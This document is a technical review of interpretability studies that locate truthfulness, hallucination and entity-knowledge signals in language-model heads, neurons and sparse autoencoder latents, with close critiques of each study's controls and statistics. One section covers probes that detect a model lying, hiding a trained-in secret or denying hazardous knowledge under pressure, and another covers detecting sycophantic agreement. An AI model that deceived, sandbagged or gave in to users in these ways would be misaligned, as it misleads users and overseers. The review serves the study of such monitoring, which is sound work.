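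The intervention changes the outputs of the K heads with the most accurate probes. At every token the model writes, it adds a fixed vector to each chosen head's output:

new output = old output + α σ θ

Here θ is the head's truth direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α sets the strength. The best direction was the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers. Li, Patel and colleagues chose K = 48 heads and α = 15, so the intervention moves each chosen head's output by 15 standard deviations along θ, far outside its normal range.

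Li, Patel and colleagues scored the answers by multiplying the share that were truthful by the share that were informative, because a model can be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment". The intervention raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. For LLaMA-7B, the score rose from 30.5% to 42.3%, but only to 31.2% with random directions in the same heads. Shifting all the heads gave 35.4%, even with the strength tuned separately. They concluded that a subset of heads plays an outsized role in truthfulness.

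Even within the best head, a second probe forced to be perpendicular to the first still did better than chance, so truth lay along more than one direction.

### Random heads work too

The comparison with random directions shows that the direction matters, but not that these particular heads do. To test the heads, Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, applied the same kind of shift in Alpaca-7B to the 16 heads with the best probes and to 16 random sets of 16 heads. Shifting the heads chosen by probes worked much better, and shifting random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

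This looks like strong evidence for a special location, but the comparison is unfair. In a head that barely separates true from false answers, the difference of means is mostly noise, so the shift may fail because it is a poor edit for that head. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads S:

r′ = r + (a·o) Σ_{h in S} W_h b_h

The vector r is the residual stream after the attention step, o contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, and W_h is the matrix through which head h writes to the stream. Training adjusted a and b to make truthful answers more likely than false ones.

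With trained edits, editing only the heads chosen by probes worked about as well as editing all heads, but editing random heads was often just as effective. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the edit to all heads, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. Each of these edits writes through a single head, but it is less local than that suggests, because the term a·o can use the outputs of every head in the layer.

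An edit can succeed at a location that never carried the signal, because whatever it adds to the residual stream reaches all later layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had similarly argued that a successful edit at a suggested location in the feed-forward layers does not show that the location was necessary or the best choice. The heads chosen by probes still had a slight advantage when Wang and Veitch compared the probabilities of fixed true and false answers, but they had no special role in the answers the model wrote.

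### How Truth Neurons selects its neurons

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, looked for smaller units in six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They used the term "neurons" for individual units in both the feed-forward and attention parts. For each TruthfulQA question, they asked the model to choose between one correct and one incorrect answer, labelled A and B in random order.

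They measured each neuron's influence with integrated gradients. This method moves a neuron's activation from a baseline value n₀ to its actual value n in small steps, here 20, and averages the slope of the output probability f along the way:

attribution = (n − n₀) × average of ∂f/∂n between n₀ and n

If only that neuron moves from its baseline to its actual value, its attribution is approximately the total change in probability. Suppose this move raises the probability of the correct letter from 0.60 to 0.66 and lowers that of the wrong letter from 0.35 to 0.30. The neuron's attributions are then 0.06 and −0.05, and its score for this question is the difference, 0.11. Taking the difference filters out neurons that only make the model more likely to answer with either letter.

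To select neurons, Li, Cao and colleagues first dropped the questions that the model answered wrongly. On each remaining question, they identified the neurons whose scores exceeded a set percentage of the highest neuron's score. They then kept only the neurons that passed this threshold on at least 40% of the questions. They used half of the questions for selection and the other half to test whether each selected neuron's average score was above zero, correcting for multiple tests.

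They then set the selected neurons to zero and measured the model's accuracy. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random neurons. The table gives percent accuracy on TruthfulQA and on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with four options per question.

| Model | Truth neurons | TruthfulQA, unchanged | TruthfulQA, random neurons off | TruthfulQA, truth neurons off | MMLU, unchanged | MMLU, truth neurons off |
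|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 58.6 | 62.1 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 49.9 | 51.9 | 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 49.4 | 50.8 | 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 43.3 | 61.3 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 181 | 58.1 | 58.5 | 50.0 | 45.2 | 44.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 49.4 | 58.7 | 55.7 |

Switching off 37 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by 19 points, while switching off 655 in OLMo-2-7B lowered it by only 1.4 points, or about 11 of the 790 questions. Accuracy on a two-option version of TriviaQA also fell for all six models, by 0.6 to 11.3 points. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that truth neurons encode truthfulness regardless of subject.

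The random neurons are a weak control because the selected neurons tend to influence the output strongly, while most random neurons have little influence. A better control would be neurons with equally large attributions that don't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. The researchers also tuned the attribution threshold by hand for each model, and they call a threshold too high if switching off the neurons it selects has little effect. The size of the drop may therefore have influenced which neurons they counted.

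### Truth, or the letter A?

OLMo-2-7B scored 50.8% before any intervention, where chance is 50% because there are two options. It showed almost no ability to tell true answers from false ones in this format, yet the method found more truth neurons in it than in any other model.

Randomly ordering the options should prevent neurons that favour a letter from looking like truth neurons, but dropping the wrongly answered questions can undo this. For example, a model that always answers A is right on about half of the questions, and the correct answer to all of those is A. Any neuron that raises the probability of "A" then has a positive score on every remaining question.

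A model's moderate preference for one answer is enough to let a neuron that has nothing to do with truth pass the test. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions when the correct answer is A and on 44% when it is B, for an overall accuracy of 62%. Once the questions it got wrong are removed, A is the correct answer to about 65% of the rest. A neuron that adds five points to A and takes five from B scores +0.10 when A is correct and −0.10 when B is correct, which averages about +0.03. With about 245 questions in the testing half, that average is 4.7 standard errors above zero, so the neuron could pass even after a correction for several thousand candidates.

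Switching off such neurons could also produce many of the results in the table. A model that always gives the same letter scores 50% when the order is random, whatever information it has about the answers. Four of the six models ended up within 0.7 points of 50%. The drop is also fairly even across TruthfulQA's categories. Li, Cao and colleagues take this as evidence of a general truth mechanism, but switching off a mechanism for choosing letters would also affect all categories about equally.

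OLMo-2-7B's other results also suggest damage to something besides truthfulness. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 50.8% to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its TriviaQA accuracy barely changed.

A preference for one letter is a less plausible explanation for Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy fell to 43.3%. If every response counts as either A or B, such a preference cannot push accuracy that far below chance. The false answers in TruthfulQA are tempting misconceptions, so the 37 neurons may really have helped the model resist them. To check, one could keep only neurons whose score is positive both when A is correct and when B is correct, and report how often the model chooses each letter before and after the intervention. Testing with free-text answers would avoid the problem of letter preference.

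### How H-Neurons finds neurons linked to false answers

*H-Neurons*, by a team at Tsinghua University, uses free-text answers to look for neurons associated with hallucination (plausible but false output). The team sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without refusing. They then used GPT-4o to mark the exact answer tokens.

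For each neuron j and token t, they calculated its share of the feed-forward layer's output:

c_jt = |z_jt| × ‖w_j‖ / ‖h_t‖

Here z_jt is the neuron's activation, w_j is the vector it writes, and h_t is the sum of all the neurons' outputs in that layer. A neuron with activation 0.5 and a vector of length 0.8, in a layer whose total output has length 20, gets a score of (0.5 × 0.8)/20 = 0.02. Because the score uses the activation's absolute value, it measures how strongly the neuron acts, regardless of the activation's sign.

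They averaged the scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over all other tokens, so each reply gave two training examples. They labeled an example 1 if it came from the answer tokens of a false reply and 0 otherwise. Answer tokens from correct replies were thus labeled 0, so that the probe would not select neurons that respond to answers in general. They fitted a logistic probe with an L1 penalty and called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons.

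The selected neurons made up between 0.01 and 0.35 per thousand of all neurons, depending on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, the share was 0.02 per thousand, or about nine neurons. The method caps these counts, because an L1 probe trained on about 4,000 examples can select at most 0.9% of Llama's neurons, however many carry the signal.

The table shows the percent accuracy of a probe on the H-neurons, followed by that of a probe on the same number of random neurons. The last column covers questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, where any confident answer is false.

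| Model | H-neurons per thousand | TriviaQA | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.01 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
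| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The H-neurons outscore random neurons by 14 to 20 points on TriviaQA and by 7 to 17 points on BioASQ, although the probe was not trained on biomedical questions. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, where the H-neurons score 43.1% and random neurons score 50.6%. *H-Neurons* nevertheless describes the advantage as consistent across all models and settings.

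The team thinks these neurons track over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for even when that means being untruthful or unsafe. They multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and tested whether models accepted false premises, followed misleading context, gave up correct answers when a user objected, or went along with harmful requests. Compliance generally rose with the factor, by about 3 percentage points per unit for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones, though not always steadily. For example, as the factor rose, Gemma-3-4B gave up correct answers more often at first and then less often.

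The compliance tests compare different factors with one another, but not with the same changes to random neurons, so they don't show how specific the effect is. The training data also fit the explanation that the neurons respond to unfamiliar subjects, as some sparse autoencoder latents do, because questions that a model always gets wrong often concern things it doesn't recognise.

The probes also worked on the models before instruction tuning, with AUROCs well above chance, and tuning generally changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of other neurons. If the neurons do track compliance, the tendency to comply must start during training on ordinary text, when the model has no user to please. The team suggests that training to predict the next token already rewards a fluent guess over an admission of ignorance.

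### Few chosen neurons against many random ones

*H-Neurons* compares the neurons it selects with a baseline of only about nine randomly chosen neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The selected neurons outperform them, which shows that the selection works better than chance, but not how the H-neurons compare with a dense probe or how many other neurons carry the signal.

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, made both comparisons with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used feed-forward neurons at the last token of the prompt, where a probe can only detect how likely the model is to answer correctly. Each neuron's score was the difference between its average values before false and before true answers, multiplied by the length of the vector it writes. They took as many of the highest-scoring neurons as the residual stream has coordinates, so that both probes had equally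 many inputs. These are the AUROCs on held-out factual prompts:

| Inputs to the linear probe | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Variable neurons with low scores | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Lowest-scoring neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Residual stream after the last layer | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

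Random neurons did slightly better than the highest-scoring ones for all three models. The scores are somewhat informative, since low-scoring neurons did badly, but they rate each neuron separately and so don't reflect whether two neurons carry the same information. The random sets probably did better because they were more varied.

An activation vector in the residual stream of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so a random set of neurons of the same size contains 0.9% of the model's 458,752 neurons. About 92% of the time, such a set would include none of the neurons in any particular group of nine. A good probe at this token therefore does not need any particular handful of neurons.

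On TriviaQA, chosen neurons beat random neurons from the same layers at every set size from 4 to 256, and the advantage was largest for the smallest sets. A linear probe on 16 chosen neurons outperformed a linear probe on the residual stream after the last layer, but this dense baseline was weak. Its AUROCs were 0.762, 0.720 and 0.749 for the three models, whereas a small neural network with rescaled inputs reached 0.826, 0.839 and 0.820 on the same vectors. On TruthfulQA, choosing neurons helped less, and for Qwen it did not help at any size.

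*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in four models answering medical questions. Neurons chosen by their individual AUROCs had an advantage over random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50, and random sets had caught up by about 300. A probe on 500 random neurons from a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.815 for a probe on the whole layer.

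Both studies suggest that the signal is spread over many neurons, some more informative than others. A probe on all of a layer's neurons can do worse than one on 500 of them only if the extra weights fit accidents of the training data, so overfitting is the likely cause. The worse result doesn't show that the remaining neurons contain no signal.

The studies agree only roughly on which layers contain these neurons and heads. Truth neurons cluster in the middle layers, with others in later layers. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) finds its most predictive feed-forward units mainly in the middle and final layers, but the words they promote have no apparent connection with truth. Li, Patel and colleagues found the best attention heads in the early and middle layers. Derogar Odolou and colleagues selected most of their neurons from the upper layers, yet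 they got the best result in five of six combinations of model and dataset by excluding the last quarter or half of the layers, so a probe doesn't necessarily need the layers where most of the chosen neurons are.

### Five diagnostics for a set of neurons

Cavus and colleagues repeated the search for H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, which each have 348,160 feed-forward neurons. On TriviaQA, nine neurons in Gemma gave an AUROC of 0.811. Eight neurons reached 0.974 on BioASQ, but four reached only 0.628 on NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions. Detection from very few neurons therefore replicates, but performance varies widely between datasets.

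They then proposed five diagnostics for the further claim that the chosen neurons are a special location:

| Diagnostic | Result that should cause concern | Result for Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of chosen neurons with unchosen ones | More than about 30% have a correlation above 0.7 with one | 19 of 22 neurons (86%) |
| Overlap between repeated fits on resampled data | Average Jaccard index below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
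| Share of the L1 selection that also ranks highest under L2 | Below 50% | 0 to 25% |
| Effect of switching the neurons off | No larger than for random neurons from the same layers | A drop of 2.4 points, against 1.4 for random neurons |
| Overlap between datasets or models | At or near zero | 0 to 0.29 between datasets |

The high correlations are unlikely to be due to chance. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the largest chance correlation between one neuron and 348,160 unrelated ones would be about 0.33, even with only 200 training examples. So nearly every chosen neuron has at least one close substitute that the probe left out.

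When the training data is resampled, the neurons selected on TriviaQA overlap with a Jaccard index of 0.47, which means that two selections of ten neurons share six or seven. The selection is far from random, but a new sample of the training data would replace three or four of the neurons on a published list of ten.

The same correlations explain the low agreement between L1 and L2. If L2 divides the weight among 50 nearly identical neurons, each may get so little that none ranks near the top. The comparison also depends on scaling, since a neuron whose scores vary widely needs only a small weight.

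Two probes can detect much of the same signal without sharing any neurons. The neurons selected for BioASQ and NQ-Open do not overlap, yet the NQ-Open probe reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. The BioASQ probe reached 0.646 on NQ-Open.

Vaddi and Vaddi report much poorer transfer for H-neurons in five models. Their probes had an average AUROC of 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 in other domains. But their six domains include detecting vulnerable code, classifying the sentiment of financial news and making moral judgments, so the probes had to predict errors on very different tasks. Cavus and colleagues, by contrast, compared three sets of factual questions.

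### What happens when the neurons are switched off

The causal effect in the Gemma experiment is small. On 500 TriviaQA questions, accuracy was 0.496 for the unchanged model, 0.472 with the nine chosen neurons switched off and 0.482 with random neurons from the same layers switched off. Switching off random neurons caused more than half as large a drop as switching off the chosen ones, and the difference between the two is 0.010, or five questions. Cavus and colleagues report a significant effect (p < 0.001), but that test compares switching off the chosen neurons with leaving the model unchanged, not with switching off random neurons.

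Switching the neurons off lowered accuracy, but it should have raised it if the neurons caused hallucination. This may be partly because Cavus and colleagues kept all neurons with non-zero weights, which could include neurons that indicate a correct answer, whereas *H-Neurons* kept only those with positive weights. Doubling the activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 0.490. Accuracy would fall in both cases if any disturbance harms the model a little, but the researchers did not test whether its other abilities suffered.

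Switching off the chosen neurons lowered MedGemma's accuracy on BioASQ from 0.486 to 0.477, while switching off random ones raised it to 0.504. This is better evidence for a specific effect, though the effect is still small.

Other groups found even weaker effects. Vaddi and Vaddi set H-neurons to zero in three models, and the rate of false answers within a domain changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant. Vankadaru and colleagues tried to reduce false medical answers by steering the neurons with the largest contributions and by steering along two directions computed from the activations. None of these methods gave reliable control across 16 combinations of model and dataset.

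These results do not contradict the compliance experiments, which measured a different behaviour. *H-Neurons* also chose the strength of its L1 penalty to maximise the sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA accuracy with the neurons suppressed. This favours sets of neurons that can be removed without much harm, which makes a large effect on factual accuracy less likely.

A few neurons can therefore be enough to detect false answers, but the evidence that these neurons cause the false answers is weak, and a probe can use many other neurons instead. A monitor may work as well with a few hundred random neurons as with a carefully chosen set. Because of the same redundancy, removing a handful of neurons may not stop hallucination, since the rest of the network may still supply the same signal.

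## Whether truth appears as a few sparse autoencoder features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so neurons may be the wrong unit to count. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead describes the same activations using a learned dictionary of features. If one of these features represented truth, the signal would be as sparse as possible in the SAE's description, even if it were spread across every neuron and every coordinate.

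### Superposition

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. A space with d dimensions can hold only d perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial activations, places 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions. The cosine similarity between a direction and its closest neighbour averages only about 0.15.

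The overlap adds noise. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√768, or 0.036, with a random sign. Suppose one feature has strength 1 and 50 others are active at the same strength. Projecting the activation vector onto the feature's direction then gives 1 plus noise of about 0.036 × √50 = 0.25, so the feature is easy to detect. With 5,000 others active, the noise would be about 2.5, too large to detect the feature reliably. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

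*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses superposition to explain why individual neurons are active in unrelated contexts. The model represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron has to take part in several features.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE tries to recover the separate features from the mixture. Its encoder turns an activation vector x with d coordinates into m latent activations, where m is much larger than d, and its decoder turns these back into an approximation of x. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, write the version they use as

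a = JumpReLU(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a W_dec + b_dec

JumpReLU sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Row j of W_dec is the direction of latent j, so x̂ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the directions of the active latents. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₀

where ‖a‖₀ is the number of active latents. The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, and the count rewards using few latents. Many SAEs penalise the sum of the latent activations instead of their number, which *Llama Scope* (2024), a large collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, describes as a common approach. This is an L1 penalty too, but it acts on the activations for each token, whereas the L1 penalty of a truth probe acts on the probe's weights.

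In the imaginary model that stores truth along (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, the signal is spread across all four coordinates, but a sparse autoencoder can represent it with a single active latent. Suppose the latent's encoder weights and decoder direction are both (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and its threshold is 1. A true statement with activation vector (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) gives the latent an activation of 3, and 3 × (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) restores the vector exactly.

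A false statement at (−1.5, −1.5, −1.5, −1.5) gives this latent an activation of zero, since latent activations cannot be negative. The SAE therefore needs a second latent pointing the opposite way, unless its constant term is already at the false end. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that trained dictionaries often contain such opposing pairs, so a single truth direction could well appear as two latents.

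Training never uses truth labels. A latent for truth can appear only if it helps to reconstruct activations with few latents.

### What a truth latent would have to do

To count as a truth feature, a latent or a small group of latents should be active on true statements and inactive on false ones, or the reverse, regardless of topic and wording. It should also separate the two about as well as a dense probe on the same activation vectors, because otherwise the probe is using signal that the latent lacks. Finally, changing its activation should affect whether the model treats a statement as true, and should do so more than an equally large change to other latents.

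Good separation on one dataset does not show that a latent represents truth. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a latent that separates fake news from real news with an AUROC of 0.968. According to its automatically generated description, it responds to "references to conspiracy theories and secretive organizations". It would presumably also be active on an accurate article about a conspiracy theory, and it would not help distinguish true from false statements about the city of Riga.

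### Selected latents against dense probes on many datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 binary classification datasets on subjects from grammar to the occupations of famous people. They recorded Gemma-2-9B's activation vectors at the last token of each text in layer 20, where dense probes did best. To build a sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe, they picked the k latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic probe with an L1 penalty on those latents, mostly with k = 16 or 128. They compared the SAE probes with five methods trained directly on the activation vectors, which were logistic regression with an L2 penalty, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

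The researchers then tested whether adding SAE probes to the other methods improved results. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score. When SAE probes were among the options, they chose one for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

They also tried small training sets, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, and found no meaningful improvement. The result for small training sets matters most here because, if a concept corresponds to a few latents, a probe restricted to a few latents should need fewer examples than one that has to fit 3,584 weights. On average, this advantage did not appear with training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples. The main results also held for Llama-3.1-8B.

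When probes read only the last token, SAE probes beat dense ones on 2.2% of datasets. The share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each latent's maximum over all tokens, but fell to 8.7% against a stronger dense baseline that learns how to weight the tokens. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes over a dense baseline that took each raw coordinate's maximum over the tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that this baseline was too weak, which fits Fujikawa and Sato's finding that taking the maximum of raw coordinates works badly.

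Their table of scores for this comparison lists 46 datasets, so the three percentages correspond to one, nine and four of them. Two of the 46 concern the correctness of claims or answers:

| Dataset | Dense probe, last token | SAE probe, last token | Dense probe with learned token weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday physical problems (right or wrong solution) | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.903 |
| Common-sense questions (true or false) | 0.695 | 0.708 | 0.697 |

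The last-token SAE probe wins on only one of the 46 datasets, the common-sense questions. This is weak evidence that truth is special, because a lead of 0.013 on one dataset could easily be luck and the physical problems show the opposite result by a wider margin. Both SAE probes also combine many latents, so neither score shows that one latent carries the signal.

Individual latents can still be informative. One seems to respond to ungrammatical text. On sentences that a standard grammar dataset had apparently mislabelled, it matched the corrected labels more often than a dense probe or a 128-latent SAE probe, both trained on the original labels. The latent was learned without labels, so it was not affected by errors in them. A latent that tracked truth could have the same advantage where human labelers confuse truth with, for example, popularity or plausibility.

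### Deception as seen through an SAE

Some of the most direct comparisons of dense and sparse features come from lie detection, which is a different task from judging statements. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained seven kinds of probe on Gemma-2-27B at layer 31 of 46, once on the activation vectors and once on the 131,072 latents of an SAE for the same layer. They trained most of the probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration.

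The tests covered four other kinds of lie. In the convincing game, the model follows an instruction to persuade the user of something false, such as that it is human. In the gender secret, it denies information about the user that it was trained to keep hidden. The harm-pressure tests place it in a dangerous context, where it either picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question or denies knowing something hazardous. Each cell gives the AUROC on dense activations, then on SAE features:

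| Probe | Gender secret | Convincing game | Harm pressure, denied knowledge | Harm pressure, wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.48 / 0.48 |
| Quadratic probe | 0.48 / 0.43 | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.54 / 0.48 | 0.51 / 0.52 |
| Truth and negation plane | 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.38 / 0.34 | 0.48 / 0.47 |
| Difference of means | 0.44 / 0.45 | 0.53 / 0.63 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.48 / 0.49 |
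| Repeated removal of directions | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.36 / 0.30 | 0.48 / 0.47 |
| Follow-up question | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.43 / 0.41 | 0.53 / 0.53 |
| Upper bound | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Average | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.42 | 0.51 / 0.51 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that SAE features preserve the signal without improving it, and name harm pressure as the main exception. That exception is slight. With SAE features, two probes gain 0.01 each on wrong choices, but every probe has a lower AUROC on denied knowledge. The quadratic probe catches 36% of these denials at its default threshold instead of 20%, because more replies pass the threshold. Its AUROC falls from 0.54 to 0.48, so it ranks lies above honest replies less reliably.

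Outside the convincing game, most of the ordinary probes score close to chance or below it, so a tie between dense and sparse features is weak evidence about either. The upper-bound probe is more informative. It is trained on half of each test set and scored on the other half, using activations recorded after the model is asked "Was your last response deceptive?". Its scores on dense and sparse features differ by at most 0.03, so the latents together keep nearly everything that a linear probe can use there. But the probe can use all the latents, so this comparison doesn't show whether a few would be enough.

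### A sparse truth direction with an unknown number of latents

In *The Hypocrisy Gap*, Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026) looked for a sparse set of truth features. They asked three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters whether an answer to a question was correct, recorded the SAE latents just before the reply, and fitted a logistic probe with an L1 penalty to separate correct from incorrect answers. They then rescaled the probe's weights to length one and used them as the truth direction.

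They don't report how many latents have non-zero weights. The training data limit the probe to at most 1,600 latents, since there are up to 1,000 questions with two prompts each, and 80% of the prompts are used for training. They also don't report the direction's accuracy on true and false claims or compare it with a dense probe, so the experiment cannot show whether few latents represent truth or how much accuracy a sparse direction loses.

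They report scores only for detecting sycophancy. In the test, a user insists on a wrong answer, and the model explains its reasoning before agreeing or disagreeing. The hypocrisy gap is the direction's score for the correct claim in a neutral prompt (T) minus its average score over the explanation (F), with both scores standardised. The gap predicts whether the model agrees with the user with an AUROC of 0.73 for Gemma, 0.59 for Llama and 0.55 for Qwen. A baseline using the probabilities of the two verdicts scores 0.42 to 0.50.

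For Gemma and Llama, the explanation's score alone (F) predicts agreement better than T − F does. Low values of F predict agreement with an AUROC of 0.76 for Gemma and 0.64 for Llama. Much of the result may therefore come from differences between explanations that support the user and those that contradict them, rather than from a mismatch with a separate truth signal.

In a further experiment, fine-tuning the SAE on sycophancy data raised the AUROC to 0.96 for a larger Gemma model and 0.94 for Mistral. Shiromani and colleagues call these SAEs specialised diagnostic tools. Because the SAEs were adapted to the task, these scores are not evidence that truth was a sparse feature in the general-purpose SAE.

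### Latents that change under instructions to deceive

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct label factual statements as true or false. One system prompt described an honest assistant, another described a dishonest assistant that must answer incorrectly, and a neutral prompt mentioned neither. In each layer, they averaged every latent over the dataset and identified the two whose averages differed most between the honest and dishonest prompts.

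These latents behaved almost like switches. One in Llama's layer 16, for example, was active almost exclusively under the honest prompt. Long and colleagues describe the latents they found as a compact "honesty subspace". The honest and neutral prompts activated very similar sets of latents, while the dishonest prompt changed the set sharply from about layer 10.

However, this selection rule would tend to miss a truth feature. The same statements appear under both prompts, so a latent that depended only on whether a statement is true would have the same average activation under both, and the difference would be zero. A latent for the model's answer would also show little difference on a balanced dataset, because reversing every answer leaves the numbers of "True" and "False" answers unchanged. The rule is more likely to select latents that respond to the instruction, perhaps simply to words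 such as "dishonest" and "deceptive".

Long and colleagues did not test whether altering the latents changes the answers. A latent's response to a deceptive prompt is weak evidence about whether it drives the answer, since Tiwari and colleagues found that the latents most aligned with a truth probe are mostly not the ones that do.

### Known and unknown entities

The best evidence for a sparse feature close to truth comes from Ferrando and colleagues, who looked for latents that respond to whether a model has information about a person or thing. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 models to complete facts about them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, counted it as unknown if the model got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

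They then recorded SAE latents at the last token of each name. A latent's separation score for known entities is the share of known names on which it is active minus the share of unknown ones:

s = f_known − f_unknown

To find general latents, they ranked each one by its lowest score among the four types, so a latent with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 ranks below one with 0.5 on every type. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

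The best latents worked across all four entity types. The known-entity latent was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity latent on "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men". In the 2-billion-parameter model, the separation between known and unknown entities peaked around layer 9 of 26. The unknown-entity latents were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

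Altering the latents also changed behaviour. The researchers added a latent's direction, scaled to about twice the residual stream's usual length, to the stream at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's question. Increasing the unknown-entity latent made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, far more than it declined when unaltered, and also made it decline to say where LeBron James was born. Increasing the known-entity latent made it invent a date of birth for Wilson Brown. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

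Later attention heads normally fetch facts from the last token of a name. Increasing the unknown-entity latent lowered their attention to that token, even for well-known names. This is some evidence that the latent works by making facts harder to retrieve.

Recognising an entity is different from judging a claim about it. An entity latent at "Riga" has the same value whether the sentence goes on to name Latvia or Peru, so its AUROC on such pairs is exactly 0.5. A model can recognise Riga in a false statement, or have no information about the village in a true one. Entity latents indicate whether the model can check the claim, and the result of that check can only appear at a later token.

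They can still predict errors, because models make more mistakes about unfamiliar subjects. Ferrando and colleagues also searched for latents that separate correct from wrong answers just before the model begins its answer. The best one in the chat model Gemma 2B had an AUROC of 0.732 across films, cities and songs. In ordinary text, it activated on passages about missing information, such as one about a fire whose cause was still under investigation. Like any signal measured before the answer, it can only reflect an expectation about the question.

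### One latent against a dense probe

Vicentino (2026), in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search for entity latents on Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model trained for reasoning, and added dense probes. These are the AUROCs for distinguishing known from unknown entities across types:

| Probe | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best single latent, layer 31 | 0.814 | 0.731–0.898 |
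| Difference of means | 0.859 | |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty, layer 32 | 0.887 | 0.823–0.941 |

Vicentino calls the latent and the logistic probe statistically indistinguishable. Their intervals overlap, but they are wide. If the two scores are treated as independent, their difference of 0.073 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the data are consistent with both a tie and a lead of 0.17 for the dense probe. Comparing the probes example by example would probably be more precise. The result does show that one latent out of roughly 65,000 carries much of the signal, which would be very unlikely if entity recognition were spread evenly over the dictionary.

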